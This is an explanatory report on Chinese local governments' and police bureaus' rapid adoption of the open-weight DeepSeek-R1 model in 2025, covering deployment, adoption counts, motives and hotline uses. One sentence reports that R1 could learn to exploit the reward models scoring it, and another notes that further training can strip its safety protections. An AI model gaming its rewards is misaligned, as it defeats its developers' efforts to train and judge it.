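# The adoption of DeepSeek by Chinese local governments and police in 2025

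## What is DeepSeek, and which parts of the Chinese state took it up?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a text model that anyone may download and run, and within weeks Chinese local governments were installing it. Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, had R1 on its government cloud by 10 February and opened it to every city agency on 16 February, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Beijing's city government began using it on 4 March. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (China Brief, 2025) cites a think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had adopted it by early March. A number of police bureaus also announced that they had adopted the model.

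The speed is surprising because the Chinese Communist Party has spent years building controls over what Chinese citizens can see through software. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, data security and algorithms, published a draft rule for generative AI. It would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and of everything their models produced. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call that standard effectively impossible to meet, and the regulator softened the rule by July after scholars and companies objected. Less than two years later, offices of the same state were using a model that falls well short of the original standard. The adoption of DeepSeek looks like a counter-example to the view, held by some writers on AI, that autocracies will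 deploy the technology slowly because they fear what they cannot control. Whether it is one depends first on what the software does, whose machines it runs on, and which officials had the authority to install it.

### What kind of model R1 is

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), adding it, and predicting again. It answers questions the same way. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct next token more likely. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's technical paper (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them to produce each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

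R1 is also a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. DeepSeek's engineers got this behaviour largely by trial and error. For a first version, R1-Zero, they took problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a simple program could check, and had the model make 16 attempts at each. The checking program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$, and the training procedure then compared that reward with those of the whole group:

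$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. At this stage, nobody showed the model how to reason. It began to produce longer working, with checks and second tries, because this earned more reward, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the engineers added example conversations and a final round of training in which other models scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

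R1's results in mathematics are rather weak evidence of how well it drafts office paperwork. During training, a program can mark a sum right or wrong, but it cannot mark a reply to a resident about a disputed benefit, or a summary of a long file. Guo and colleagues report that they could not build a dependable reward for writing in general. They used scores from other models only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because R1 could learn to exploit those models if they were used for longer.

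Language models can hallucinate, or present false output as fact, because they produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation can be false. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of short factual questions, and it answered 30.1% correctly. It answered 63.7% correctly on a Chinese counterpart. It did much better on MATH-500, a mathematics test, where it solved 97.3% of the problems. The two factual scores are not hallucination rates, because questions the model declined to answer also counted as not correct. An office should get better results if it supplies the relevant regulation with the question than if it relies on the model's memory. But R1 as released could not use a search engine or calculator by itself, so somebody had to write the software that finds the regulation and gives it to the model. The chip company NVIDIA warns in its model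 card, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, that answers may be inaccurate or leave out key information.

The same card lists text as R1's only input and output, so the model cannot analyse video, recognise a face or read a number plate from a camera. Some announcements in 2025 credited DeepSeek with more than handling text. According to China Brief, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan claimed three weeks after the release that it was using DeepSeek at its gates to recognise and track cargo, vehicles and customs seals. If the model was R1, another system must have processed the images and passed the results to it as text. DeepSeek also has separate models that handle images, including VL2, so the company's name in an announcement does not always identify the product. When a police bureau mentions DeepSeek together with surveillance cameras, a sensible first guess is that it is using two separate systems.

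R1 is now an old model. DeepSeek's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists V3.1 and V3.2 as successors, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) includes a later version, V4.1 Flash, among the systems tested, with a date of 10 September 2026.

### Open weights and local deployment

DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights, the files that hold the model's trained parameters, under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them. A model released this way has open weights. Most leading American AI companies keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet.

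A government office could therefore use R1 without dealing with DeepSeek at all. Anyone who types a question into DeepSeek's own website sends it to DeepSeek's servers, which is awkward if the text contains a draft policy or a resident's complaint with name and address. Under local deployment, the agency runs the model on servers that it or its government cloud controls, and the data need not go to an outside company. A local copy is also unaffected by problems with DeepSeek's public service. Users of that service in early 2025 kept getting a "server busy" message, and China Brief also notes repeated denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. The local copy stays the same until the agency replaces it, which is convenient for testing but also means that an office can go on using R1 long after DeepSeek has moved to newer models.

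The agency bears the costs, including hardware. At one byte per parameter, the full model takes up about 671 gigabytes of memory before it processes any questions, far more than a desktop computer has. China Brief lists the shortage of computing infrastructure in many parts of the country among the main obstacles to adoption.

DeepSeek offered a way round this with six smaller models, which it made by distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. According to DeepSeek's model card, they range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and are built on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3, from the American company Meta. By the same arithmetic as before, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer can supply. IBM's *DeepSeek*, an explainer for general readers, warns that the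 distilled models are "fundamentally different from R1" despite their names. So an office that announces it has deployed DeepSeek may have a very large reasoning model in a city data centre or a small Alibaba model, trained to imitate R1, on one machine. Shenzhen specified the full version, but many readers will have assumed that other offices were using it too.

The other drawback is that an agency running the model itself is responsible for what it produces. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and better when DeepSeek adds a separate risk control system around it. They also acknowledge that users can remove the built-in protections by training the model further. An agency that downloads the weights doesn't get the risk control system and has to arrange its own. Open weights gave officials considerable control over where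 their data went and which version they ran, but much less over whether an answer was true.

### Three kinds of network

"Local" can describe several arrangements because Chinese officials work on more than one network. The public internet carries the websites and apps that residents use. The e-government external network is the state's own network for unclassified work, and classified work runs on separate systems. The e-government network is "external" only in contrast to the classified systems, and it is not open to the public. Some translators call it the "government affairs extranet."

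*湖南省电子政务外网安全管理暂行办法*, Hunan province's interim rules on the security of its section of the external network, describes five tiers, from the province through cities, counties and townships to villages, with a link to the national network. The network connects Party committees, governments, legislatures, courts and prosecutors' offices, and carries their unclassified systems. Under the Hunan rules, a new system on the network must pass a security assessment before it offers services to the public.

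In Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, for example, the data bureau installed DeepSeek-R1 on this network. According to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025), the model runs entirely inside the external network, and nothing has to be uploaded to the internet. Staff use a small app connected to an existing city database to ask the model questions, filter queries or correct errors in documents. The bureau also opened an interface through which districts, banners (the Inner Mongolian equivalent of counties) and townships can connect their own databases. One installation can therefore serve dozens of offices, each of which might announce that it has DeepSeek.

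Shenzhen planned a more public use for R1, advising residents round the clock. That requires the public to be able to reach the model from the internet, even if the government owns the servers. Neither city described putting R1 on a classified system, so their announcements are not evidence that the model handles state secrets.

### Centre, localities and police

Below the central government, China has provinces, then prefectures (mostly cities, such as Ordos), then counties and urban districts, then townships. A few very large cities, including Beijing and Chongqing, rank as provinces. Each of the main levels has a Party committee that outranks the government at that level. Local governments provide most of the services residents use, including the 12345 hotline, which takes non-emergency complaints and questions.

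DeepSeek adoption began at these lower levels. As of late March 2025, the central government had not announced whether it would adopt the model itself, according to China Brief. It was already promoting AI use, however, through the "AI+" initiative, the central programme for spreading AI through the economy, which Premier Li Qiang launched in his annual government work report in March 2024. The 2025 report was the first to mention large models, and it promised support for their "extensive application". By the time Li delivered it in March, Shenzhen and Ordos had installed R1. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders responded to R1's success by encouraging local governments to speed up AI deployment. That fits with what these cities did, but encouragement, unlike an order, leaves a mayor free to choose the product and the pace.

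The same paper describes a longer pattern in which the Party loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. By that pattern, the confidence that followed R1 should have brought new restrictions. The paper argues that the weak economy favored looser control instead, and that this was the first time since 2017 that the two pressures had conflicted. This reading is plausible, but the cycle has repeated too few times to be a good basis for prediction, and the paper acknowledges that Beijing's next moves have become harder to foresee.

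A public security bureau is the police authority of a province, city or county, and its hierarchy runs up to the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing. The political scientist Yuhua Wang (2014), in *Empowering the Police*, found that local leaders have more control over a bureau than this hierarchy does. Local Party committees control the appointment of senior officers, while the police authority one level up may only "assist" with "suggestions". If the two seriously disagree, the matter can go to a higher level, where the Party committee, not the police organ, decides. Most of a bureau's budget also comes from the local government. Police technology therefore does not necessarily come down the hierarchy by command.

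Wang also found that from 2003 the Party encouraged its committees at every level to give the police chief a seat on the committee's inner circle or a deputy post in the government, and that chiefs with such seats bargained more successfully for money. A city's police chief is therefore often present when the city decides what to buy.

This research is more than a decade old, and the balance may have shifted since, but the formal arrangement remains. 囊谦县公安局, the police bureau of Nangqian county in Qinghai province, is officially a working department of the county government. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government (2026), in *Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Public Security*, requires the city's police to carry out the arrangements of the municipal Party committee, the municipal government and the Ministry of Public Security, in that order. A bureau that installed R1 in February 2025 could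 have been following its city's leaders, its ministry or both. If Wang's account of police budgets still holds, most of the money for the servers came from the city.

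## How many public bodies adopted it, and why so quickly?

Chinese local governments had been trying out large language models for more than a year when R1 came out. At the end of 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reviewed the market. Its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* describes government use in China as still exploratory but lists at least 56 suppliers with products for the sector. Twenty-nine of them were competing in public services, for example with systems that answer residents' questions. They had reason to expect customers, because calls to Beijing's 12345 hotline had risen from 11 million in 2020 to almost 76 million in 2022, and 88% of the 2022 calls were simple enquiries.

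Suppliers usually took a general model, trained it further on government data and sold the customised result. Baidu worked with the city of Wuxi on a hotline assistant, and Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, used Intellifusion's Tianshu model. Futian, another Shenzhen district, released a model for government work in July 2023, based on Huawei's Pangu. When Futian connected DeepSeek in February 2025, it called the result version 2.0, according to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, a fact sheet by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025).

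Earlier AI projects explain some of the speed. Longgang and Futian already had such projects under way, so adopting DeepSeek could mean connecting one more model to existing software, a much smaller job than building a new system. "Adopted DeepSeek" therefore sometimes describes a change of model in a project that was well over a year old.

### The first weeks

Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, was among the first to announce that it was using DeepSeek's models. On 9 February its government posted that R1 and V3 were available on a city platform that supplies cloud computing and storage. On 10 February, 21 days after R1's release, a Shenzhen news outlet reported that Longgang district had made R1 available to every department on its external network. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) covered both announcements.

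Changsha, the capital of Hunan, announced its own version, CS-DeepSeek, on 15 February, and Shenzhen opened R1 to all its agencies the next day. By 17 February, Guangzhou and Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, also had DeepSeek on their external networks. Jiang, Li and Yuan (2025), in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*, counted at least eight cities that had announced an integration by that day. According to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025), Futian introduced 70 "AI employees" on 18 February.

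China News Service reported on 19 February that Liaoning, a northeastern province, had connected DeepSeek to its 12345 hotline. The agency gave an expected 20-fold gain in the efficiency of organising data, a figure that Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025) repeated. A later China Brief article, *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* (2025), cites the provincial newspaper's claim on 17 March that the government was now sending complaints to the right departments more efficiently. Beijing's city government began using DeepSeek on 4 March, with an app that advises companies on registration and forms.

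The first adopters were mostly rich southern and eastern cities and their districts, followed closely by several provincial capitals. Beijing adopted it six weeks after the release, which is still very fast for a government but does not suggest that the capital led the way.

### What the counts count

Foreign writers tend to quote the think tank Zhiding's count of 72 provincial and city governments by early March. Zhiding belongs to a technology media company, which also published a user's handbook, *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025), that February. China Brief reports that the 72 had "fully deployed" the model but does not explain how Zhiding checked. A media company counting within seven weeks of the release very probably collected public announcements rather than inspecting each government's systems.

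Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and about 330 at the prefecture level, so 72 would be roughly a fifth of them. That is a lot for seven weeks, though Zhiding found no adoption by the other four-fifths. The counts of eight and, three weeks later, 72 are not directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues counted only cities and offered their number as a minimum.

*DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, a paper from People's Zhongke on the problems of using DeepSeek in government services, gives a larger figure of over 100 "government units". People's Zhongke is a technology firm that sells AI products together with People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper. Its researchers call their count incomplete. They counted units that had "connected" to DeepSeek, a looser condition than full deployment.

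The count of more than 100 units probably came before the count of 72 governments, so the two numbers should not be read as growth. China Brief summarises advice dated 24 February from a source it calls People AI, and the risks and recommendations match those of the People's Zhongke paper, in the same order. If this is the same text, the firm's count predates Zhiding's. The totals differ because a "unit" can be a single bureau or district. Shenzhen counts once in a tally of cities, but a tally of units could separately include the city's data bureau, Longgang, Futian, Longhua and any other agency that put out a notice.

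Procurement records should be stronger evidence of adoption, since a tender commits an agency to spending money. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which buyers explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. But these documents concerned the armed forces, and the evidence for the police was thinner. Tenders would also miss many local governments, because a city that downloads free weights onto a cloud it already runs may not need to issue one.

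None of these figures establishes exactly how many public bodies adopted DeepSeek. At most, they suggest that several dozen governments and well over a hundred separate offices had announced adopting it by March, and the number of offices relies on a firm's incomplete count. The figures provide even less evidence of what happened after the announcements.

### Announced, installed and used

Some documents that mention DeepSeek don't describe an actual system. Xiamen published a list of more than 100 possible uses of AI in its city and district governments, and a few entries recommend DeepSeek by name. Each entry includes a contact, presumably so that AI companies can pitch their products, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the list. These entries invite companies to offer systems, so counting them as adoptions would be a mistake.

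An announcement that a system is finished can also come before the work is done. The best evidence comes from people who sell "all-in-one machines", servers that arrive with DeepSeek already loaded. Erica Zhao, a reporter for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, interviewed some of them, and *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, presents her findings in English. Sellers commonly reach a deal, advertise it, and only then adapt the machine to the customer's work. Reliability tests, on-site debugging and client training can take months. A mid-February notice that an office had "completed" its integration may therefore mean only that it had bought a machine.

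Zhao also asked about repeat orders. Only one leading manufacturer reported any, a sale of two machines to a research institute. Enquiries fell from hundreds a day in early March to just over ten a day from April. According to Ding, the early buyers among state firms and local governments wanted to boast of having DeepSeek and gave little thought to whether the full model or a distilled one was better value.

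This is strong evidence about sales of the machines but weaker evidence about adoption by governments. Salespeople in a falling market may have a biased view of their customers, and a buyer whose machine works may not need another within a few months. Ding presents the all-in-one machine as the way Chinese local governments put such models to use, but in several of the best-documented cases, Shenzhen used its government cloud, and Guangzhou, Hohhot and Ordos used their external networks, where one installation can serve many offices. Low machine sales are weak evidence about those cities and better evidence about a county bureau or hospital that wanted its own DeepSeek installation.

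The published numbers mostly measure access rather than actual use. Shenzhen Daily reports that Longgang's system provides support for "over 20,000 civil servants", which is the number who could use it, not the number who did. Futian's 70 AI employees are 70 accounts, as the Legislative Council Secretariat explains, and somebody still has to log in to them.

Chinese agencies can measure how much their AI systems are used when they want to. Shenzhen's Intermediate Court launched a system to assist judges in June 2024, before R1 existed. By March 2025, according to the same fact sheet, it had carried out 4.74 million instructions and helped to draft 160,000 judicial documents. These figures make the court look good, and nobody outside it seems to have audited them, but they do measure use. The DeepSeek announcements of February and March mostly gave the number of departments, "scenarios" and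 digital employees instead.

Guangzhou reported that average waiting time on its hotline had dropped by 43% and that 97% of calls now went to the right place. Jiang and colleagues published these figures on 18 February, when the city had only recently installed DeepSeek, and the city credited the model together with "other new technologies". It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from DeepSeek.

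### Free weights and willing sellers

Because R1's weights were free, a city could get a model before it had a supplier, whereas in the market CAICT described it needed the supplier first. Chen Geng, who heads infrastructure at Guangzhou's data administration, told Jiang and colleagues that DeepSeek's open-source ecosystem made it easier for governments at every level down to the county to adopt AI. Singer and Sheehan write that it would be ruinously expensive for each province to train an advanced model, but that with a good open one a province can build applications for its own needs at a fraction of the cost. Experts consulted by Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, also thought that cost-efficient models like DeepSeek were driving wider adoption.

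Price can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek released V3, another open model, on 26 December 2024, but none of the deployments described above dates from the weeks between V3 and R1. Much of what changed in January was that DeepSeek became famous. According to Zhiding's handbook, its score on the WeChat index, which measures attention on China's main messaging app, reached about 60 million on 28 December, after V3, and 980 million on 31 January, after R1. R1 was also better at reasoning, so this comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of quality. But by February officials no longer had to explain to most people what DeepSeek was, as they would have if they had installed V3 at New Year.

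Adoption was faster because sellers had their sales networks in place before DeepSeek arrived. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all put DeepSeek on their cloud platforms, Shenzhen Daily reports, although each had its own model to promote. The hardware firms H3C and IEIT Systems, a subsidiary of the server maker Inspur, appear on CAICT's 2023 list with their models LinSeer and Yuan. In 2025 they were among the biggest sellers of machines loaded with DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, Zhao concluded that relationships with customers had decided who won that business.

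These firms also tailored their pitches to officials. In a collection of views on city government that Peking University (2025) published in April, Xiao Xue, the chairman of Inspur's cloud business, called the present a "Sputnik" moment and quoted what the premier's annual report said about the wide use of large models. He presented Inspur as the company to run intelligent systems in every setting. Local governments sometimes paid to bring AI into public services. In December 2024, Shenzhen promised to spend up to 50 million yuan a year (about $7 million) on opening areas such as public services to AI applications and encouraging companies to develop products for them.

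DeepSeek's low price also doesn't fully explain its adoption, because public bodies still had to pay for computers to run the free weights. Singer and Sheehan note that local governments and state firms hurried to deploy DeepSeek despite billions of dollars in debt. An indebted city has good reason to prefer a free model to an expensive one, but less reason to start a new project at all unless it benefits the city's leaders in some other way.

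### Signals, rivalry and orders

On 17 February Xi Jinping met a group of leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The meeting was a signal of support for private business and especially for technology, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, which reprints a South China Morning Post report. The meeting did not set off the first adoptions, since Suzhou, Longgang, Changsha and the Shenzhen city government had all made their announcements by 16 February.

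The meeting could well have encouraged later adopters, because a company whose founder has just met the Party's general secretary is a politically safe choice. The next day, officials in Laibin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, were told to "proactively embrace and learn new technologies" and use AI in making decisions. But the Party chief of Zhengzhou, An Wei, had given his officials a similar message about DeepSeek on 15 February, two days before the meeting. The jump in the counts between mid-February and early March is equally consistent with an effect of Xi's signal and with ordinary imitation.

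Some observers think the push was more direct. Alfred Wu, who studies Chinese public governance at the National University of Singapore, told the Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that Beijing had sent local governments a "top-down" directive to use AI. Singer and Sheehan instead describe the AI+ initiative as "a rallying cry" that makes it easier to mobilise resources but does not assign tasks to each ministry. Their account fits February better. If a single directive had started the adoption, provinces would probably have moved first and passed it down, but one district adopted DeepSeek before its own city did. Wu's directive may explain more about the months that followed.

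Competition between local governments can spread a technology without a directive. Singer and Sheehan write that provincial leaders wanted to attract investment and show that they were competent administrators. They compare the surge with the aftermath of the 2017 national AI plan, when local governments and state firms rushed to buy and promote AI to show that they could advance the leadership's priorities. This competition rewards early, visible adoption. A city that installs a famous Chinese model can report it to its superiors within weeks. If the system turns out to be little used, that becomes clear only slowly and out of public view.

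The cities' own publicity fits this account. In February the Shenzhen government claimed on its website only that Shenzhen was the first city in Guangdong province to offer R1 to all its agencies. By 2 April the same site carried Shenzhen Daily's claim that Shenzhen was the first city "in the country" to announce DeepSeek in government services, although Suzhou had posted its announcement on 9 February. Shenzhen might answer that Suzhou's platform was a computing service and not a government office. Local governments also chose names that make good headlines. Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi, branded its programme "DeepSeek + government affairs", Futian had its AI employees and Beijing had its "AI civil servant".

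The argument that officials adopted DeepSeek to advance their careers rests on the pattern of adoption and its resemblance to 2017. This evidence does not prove what any particular mayor was thinking. Officials do not say publicly that they bought a system to get promoted, and an official who sincerely wanted shorter queues at the service counter would have acted in much the same way.

Some superiors gave explicit orders. A county Party secretary in Guangxi ordered his cadres (Party and government officials) to download DeepSeek onto their devices, saying it would make them more capable and prepare them for future advances. In Shaanxi, a district deputy secretary called AI a "new hoe" and said adopting it was "not optional but mandatory". His Chinese phrase borrows from exams and means roughly "not a multiple-choice question but one everybody has to answer". The Chinese press reported the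 two cases on 20 and 25 February, according to *A Tool Tuned for Social Governance*.

Local governments gave officials training along with instructions to use DeepSeek. In Dalian's Jinpu New Area, more than 1,300 people, including key officials and representatives of over 500 companies, attended a DeepSeek session on 14 February. Zhengzhou brought in a Tsinghua University professor the next day, and the city's policy research office gave its staff a manual on how AI could help them advise the Party committee. The South China Morning Post reported that this appeared to be the first time Chinese officials had been urged to use one specific model in making decisions.

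The orders came too late to explain the first installations. They also spread DeepSeek among individual officials, while data bureaus were installing it for whole cities. The full R1 is far too large for a phone, so a cadre who downloaded "DeepSeek" to one would almost certainly have been using the company's public app. That counts as use, perhaps more so than an idle machine in a data centre does, but it is not local deployment, so a count of government installations would not include it.

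### Copycat adoption and waste

Complaints began inside China during the rush. On 19 February the Shanghai Observer (2025) published a commentary, *DeepSeek接入政务系统,公务员要下岗了?* ("DeepSeek has joined government systems. Are civil servants about to lose their jobs?"). It welcomed the new enthusiasm, contrasting it with officials' old habit of waiting to see how a technology turned out, but warned agencies to check whether their hardware could handle the load before launching a service. It also cited Shi Zheng, a deputy to Shanghai's legislature, as saying that so many people ring the 12345 hotline because real people still answer it.

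Researchers at People's Zhongke were blunter. They describe a mood of "你上我也上" ("you launch it, so I'll launch it too"), with little thought about what an office needed or what the system would achieve. They write that a few places had exaggerated their achievements in public, and that some local governments had spent heavily on DeepSeek and computing equipment, then found that the technology did not suit their work or that they had few uses for it. Without a longer-term plan, they add, an office may have to upgrade or even rebuild the system within months.

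Their most telling example concerns administrative approvals, such as permits. An AI system greatly shortened some steps, but the office then had to create new posts to check its output, and the total cost rose. A faster step saves money only if the staff time it frees is worth more than the cost of the system and the checkers' wages. Because AI systems hallucinate, an office that skips the checking to save money has to accept errors. The researchers name no place, give no figures and do not say that the system was DeepSeek. Their example therefore shows how an AI project can lose money, but not how often DeepSeek projects did.

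People's Zhongke also uses the end of the paper to promote its customer-service software, which combines DeepSeek with the firm's own model, Baize, and supposedly runs on limited computing power with better safeguards against error. Because the product complements DeepSeek more than it competes with it, the firm gains when governments adopt DeepSeek, and gains more if they become nervous about doing it alone. This is a reason to give less weight to the paper's remedy, and perhaps to its more dramatic warnings. The complaint about copying could still be true, and a firm with ministries among its customers had little to gain from insulting officials without cause.

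Yuan Yue, the chairman of Dataway Horizon, gave a similar warning in the Peking University collection. He told governments to avoid being "heavy on systems, light on application" and criticized inefficient "city brain" projects, the big data platforms that many Chinese cities had built earlier. He also recommended a separate budget line for algorithms and models, which could benefit his own company, one of the suppliers on CAICT's list. The best-informed critics of wasteful public spending in this debate often have a similar commercial interest.

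China's recent data centre boom suggests that a national priority can produce a lot of equipment that gets little use, and the evidence for this does not rely on sellers' claims. Chinese developers announced more than 500 new data centres in the two years after a national computing plan of February 2022, and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. The companies involved included an MSG maker and a textile maker. Many of the centres stood unused in March 2025, according to China Brief, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Centres can sit idle despite the shortage of computing power that held DeepSeek back, if the machines are in the wrong places or nobody has the skills to run them.

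The central government came to share at least some of this concern. In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) warned agencies against indiscriminate adoption and urged lower-level governments to use the systems of higher-level ones. Officials later called the problem "digital formalism", the Party's own term.

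*A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* judges that some of the rush was "merely attention-seeking experimentation". It is hard to be more precise, because nobody has published how many officials logged in, how often, or how many systems fell idle. In Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Hohhot and Ordos, data bureaus put the model on networks they run, and these installations are very likely real, whatever the staff then did with them. Display probably accounts for much more of the adoption among offices that bought a preloaded machine in February or March, judging by what the sellers told Leiphone. Most of the 72 governments and the hundred-odd units fall between these cases, and little is known about them beyond their announcements.

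## What does it do in government offices?

Most of the civilian work that Chinese offices gave DeepSeek in 2025 was reading and writing. Slides on the Fujian provincial government's website divide government uses of large models into public services, social governance, office work and support for decisions, and the early announcements mostly concerned services and paperwork. An installed model such as R1 can't do much of this without other software. Wang Lei chairs Beijing Wenge, which sells government software built around DeepSeek. Ma (2025) reports in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* that he compared installing the bare model to "having a Windows system" without Word or WeChat.

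### Answering residents and drafting documents

Residents mostly use the model through a chatbot. Shenzhen added one, called Shen Xiao i, to its public services app on 22 February 2025. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat in Hong Kong, it draws on more than 90,000 policy documents, 680,000 question-and-answer pairs and almost 10,000 guides to official procedures, and its answers were nearly 90% accurate in testing. The Secretariat does not explain who ran the test or what counted as accurate. No official reads the chatbot's answers before residents do.

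Guizhou province installed a similar assistant at a service centre in Nanming, a district of its capital, Guiyang. Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Guizhou's first AI government service assistant launched in Nanming* (2025) lists enquiries, guidance, processing and status tracking among its functions. On launch day, a resident named Yang asked how to get a refund on her medical insurance card. China Daily (2025) reports that staff guided her to the right part of the system and that she had the procedure and the list of documents within two minutes. The report does not suggest that the assistant decided whether she would get the money.

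Government offices most commonly use DeepSeek to draft documents. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, connected the full version of R1 to its office software on 26 February, and any official there can use it to write, continue, polish or summarise a document. According to Wei Jingwen's *AI公文辅助助手上线 “AI合伙人”上岗* (2025), the district promised to keep errors in document handling within 5%, but it did not define an error. A civil servant from Hebei province, surnamed Tian, told Global Times that the model produces the standard format and avoids colloquial wording (*Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek*, 2025). This is plausible, because official documents follow fixed layouts and reuse stock phrases, and a program that predicts likely text should be good at both.

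The same article describes an assistant in Wuxi that advises community workers on harder questions about mediation, the protection of minors and domestic violence, because many of them lack specialist knowledge. That lack of knowledge also makes them less able to notice when the assistant is wrong.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most of these systems need local rules that were missing from R1's training data or appeared there only in an outdated version. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

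To set it up, engineers cut regulations, service guides and old cases into short passages. A second, smaller model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector $d$, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector $q$, and the software scores every passage, typically by the angle between the two vectors:

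$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors get closer. The software pastes the few highest-scoring passages into the model's input with an instruction to answer from them, and R1 continues the text. In February 2025, Futian's government said it had built a system of this kind, connecting a knowledge base of 120 million government records to DeepSeek through embeddings, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025).

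RAG suits government work because when a rule changes, an office can replace one document in the knowledge base instead of training the model further. Chen Hailiang and Yu Miao of the University of Hong Kong, in *从人工窗口到智能问答*, report that RAG answered government queries accurately and needed far less time, computing power and money than further training. It's not always clear which method a city used. Wei calls Haizhu's million-plus hotline requests and nearly three million old documents a "training dataset", and Guiyang planned to put common questions about social security and housing funds into DeepSeek's "training". In both cases, "training" may have meant adding the material to a knowledge base.

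The method's weakness is that a passage with similar wording may not be relevant. A repealed regulation on restaurant fumes would score about as well as the one that replaced it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built a question-answering system for government hotlines, found that ordinary RAG systems screened queries inaccurately and often missed differences in what callers wanted.

### A complaint to the hotline, step by step

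DeepSeek reaches the most people through the 12345 hotline. No city seems to have published a full account of one call, so the following example uses an invented caller and combines rules from Guangzhou and Henan, software from Shenzhen and tenders from Shanghai. The Secretariat does not identify the large model behind Shenzhen's hotline assistant as DeepSeek. In the example, a woman rings 12345 because a restaurant's extractor fan blows fumes into her flat.

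1. A clerk answers and decides whether the hotline can take the case. In Guangzhou the clerk probably works for a contractor: in 2022 China Telecom supplied 850 people for 567 seats, according to the city data bureau's review of the contract (2023). Under Henan province's draft notice on the hotline (2025), clerks pass emergencies to the police, fire or ambulance lines at once and refuse matters that belong in court. Here the clerk can stop everything.

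2. A speech-recognition program turns the call into text, since R1 cannot take in sound. Shanghai's 12345 hotline sought a supplier for this service alone for 2026, and its requirements covered accuracy and speed. The clerk has heard the caller and can correct a wrong address. If nobody does, the mistake carries through to every later step.

3. The system searches the knowledge base for rules on kitchen fumes and perhaps for similar past cases. In Shenzhen, relevant information appears on the clerk's screen during the call. The clerk can ignore it but cannot easily tell if the right rule is missing. The staff who maintain the knowledge base can fix that, and in Guangzhou this is the job of the hotline centre.

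4. The model drafts a title and a summary, and proposes a category and a department. The fumes might be a matter for the environmental, market or urban management authorities, and the choice is the hardest part of the step. So far it is only a proposal.

5. The clerk accepts the proposal or changes it. In Guangzhou the hotline centre also reviews cases before forwarding them, so a second person can catch a mistake.

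6. The department investigates and answers for the result under Guangzhou's draft hotline rules, *广州12345政府服务热线管理办法实施细则*. If the case has come to the wrong office, that office will presumably try to send it back. Somebody still has to visit the restaurant.

7. The hotline contacts the caller again and files the case. She can object that the fan is still running. Shenzhen has automated some of these follow-up calls and reports that this made them more than four times as efficient. If no clerk looks at what the automated call recorded, her objection may go nowhere.

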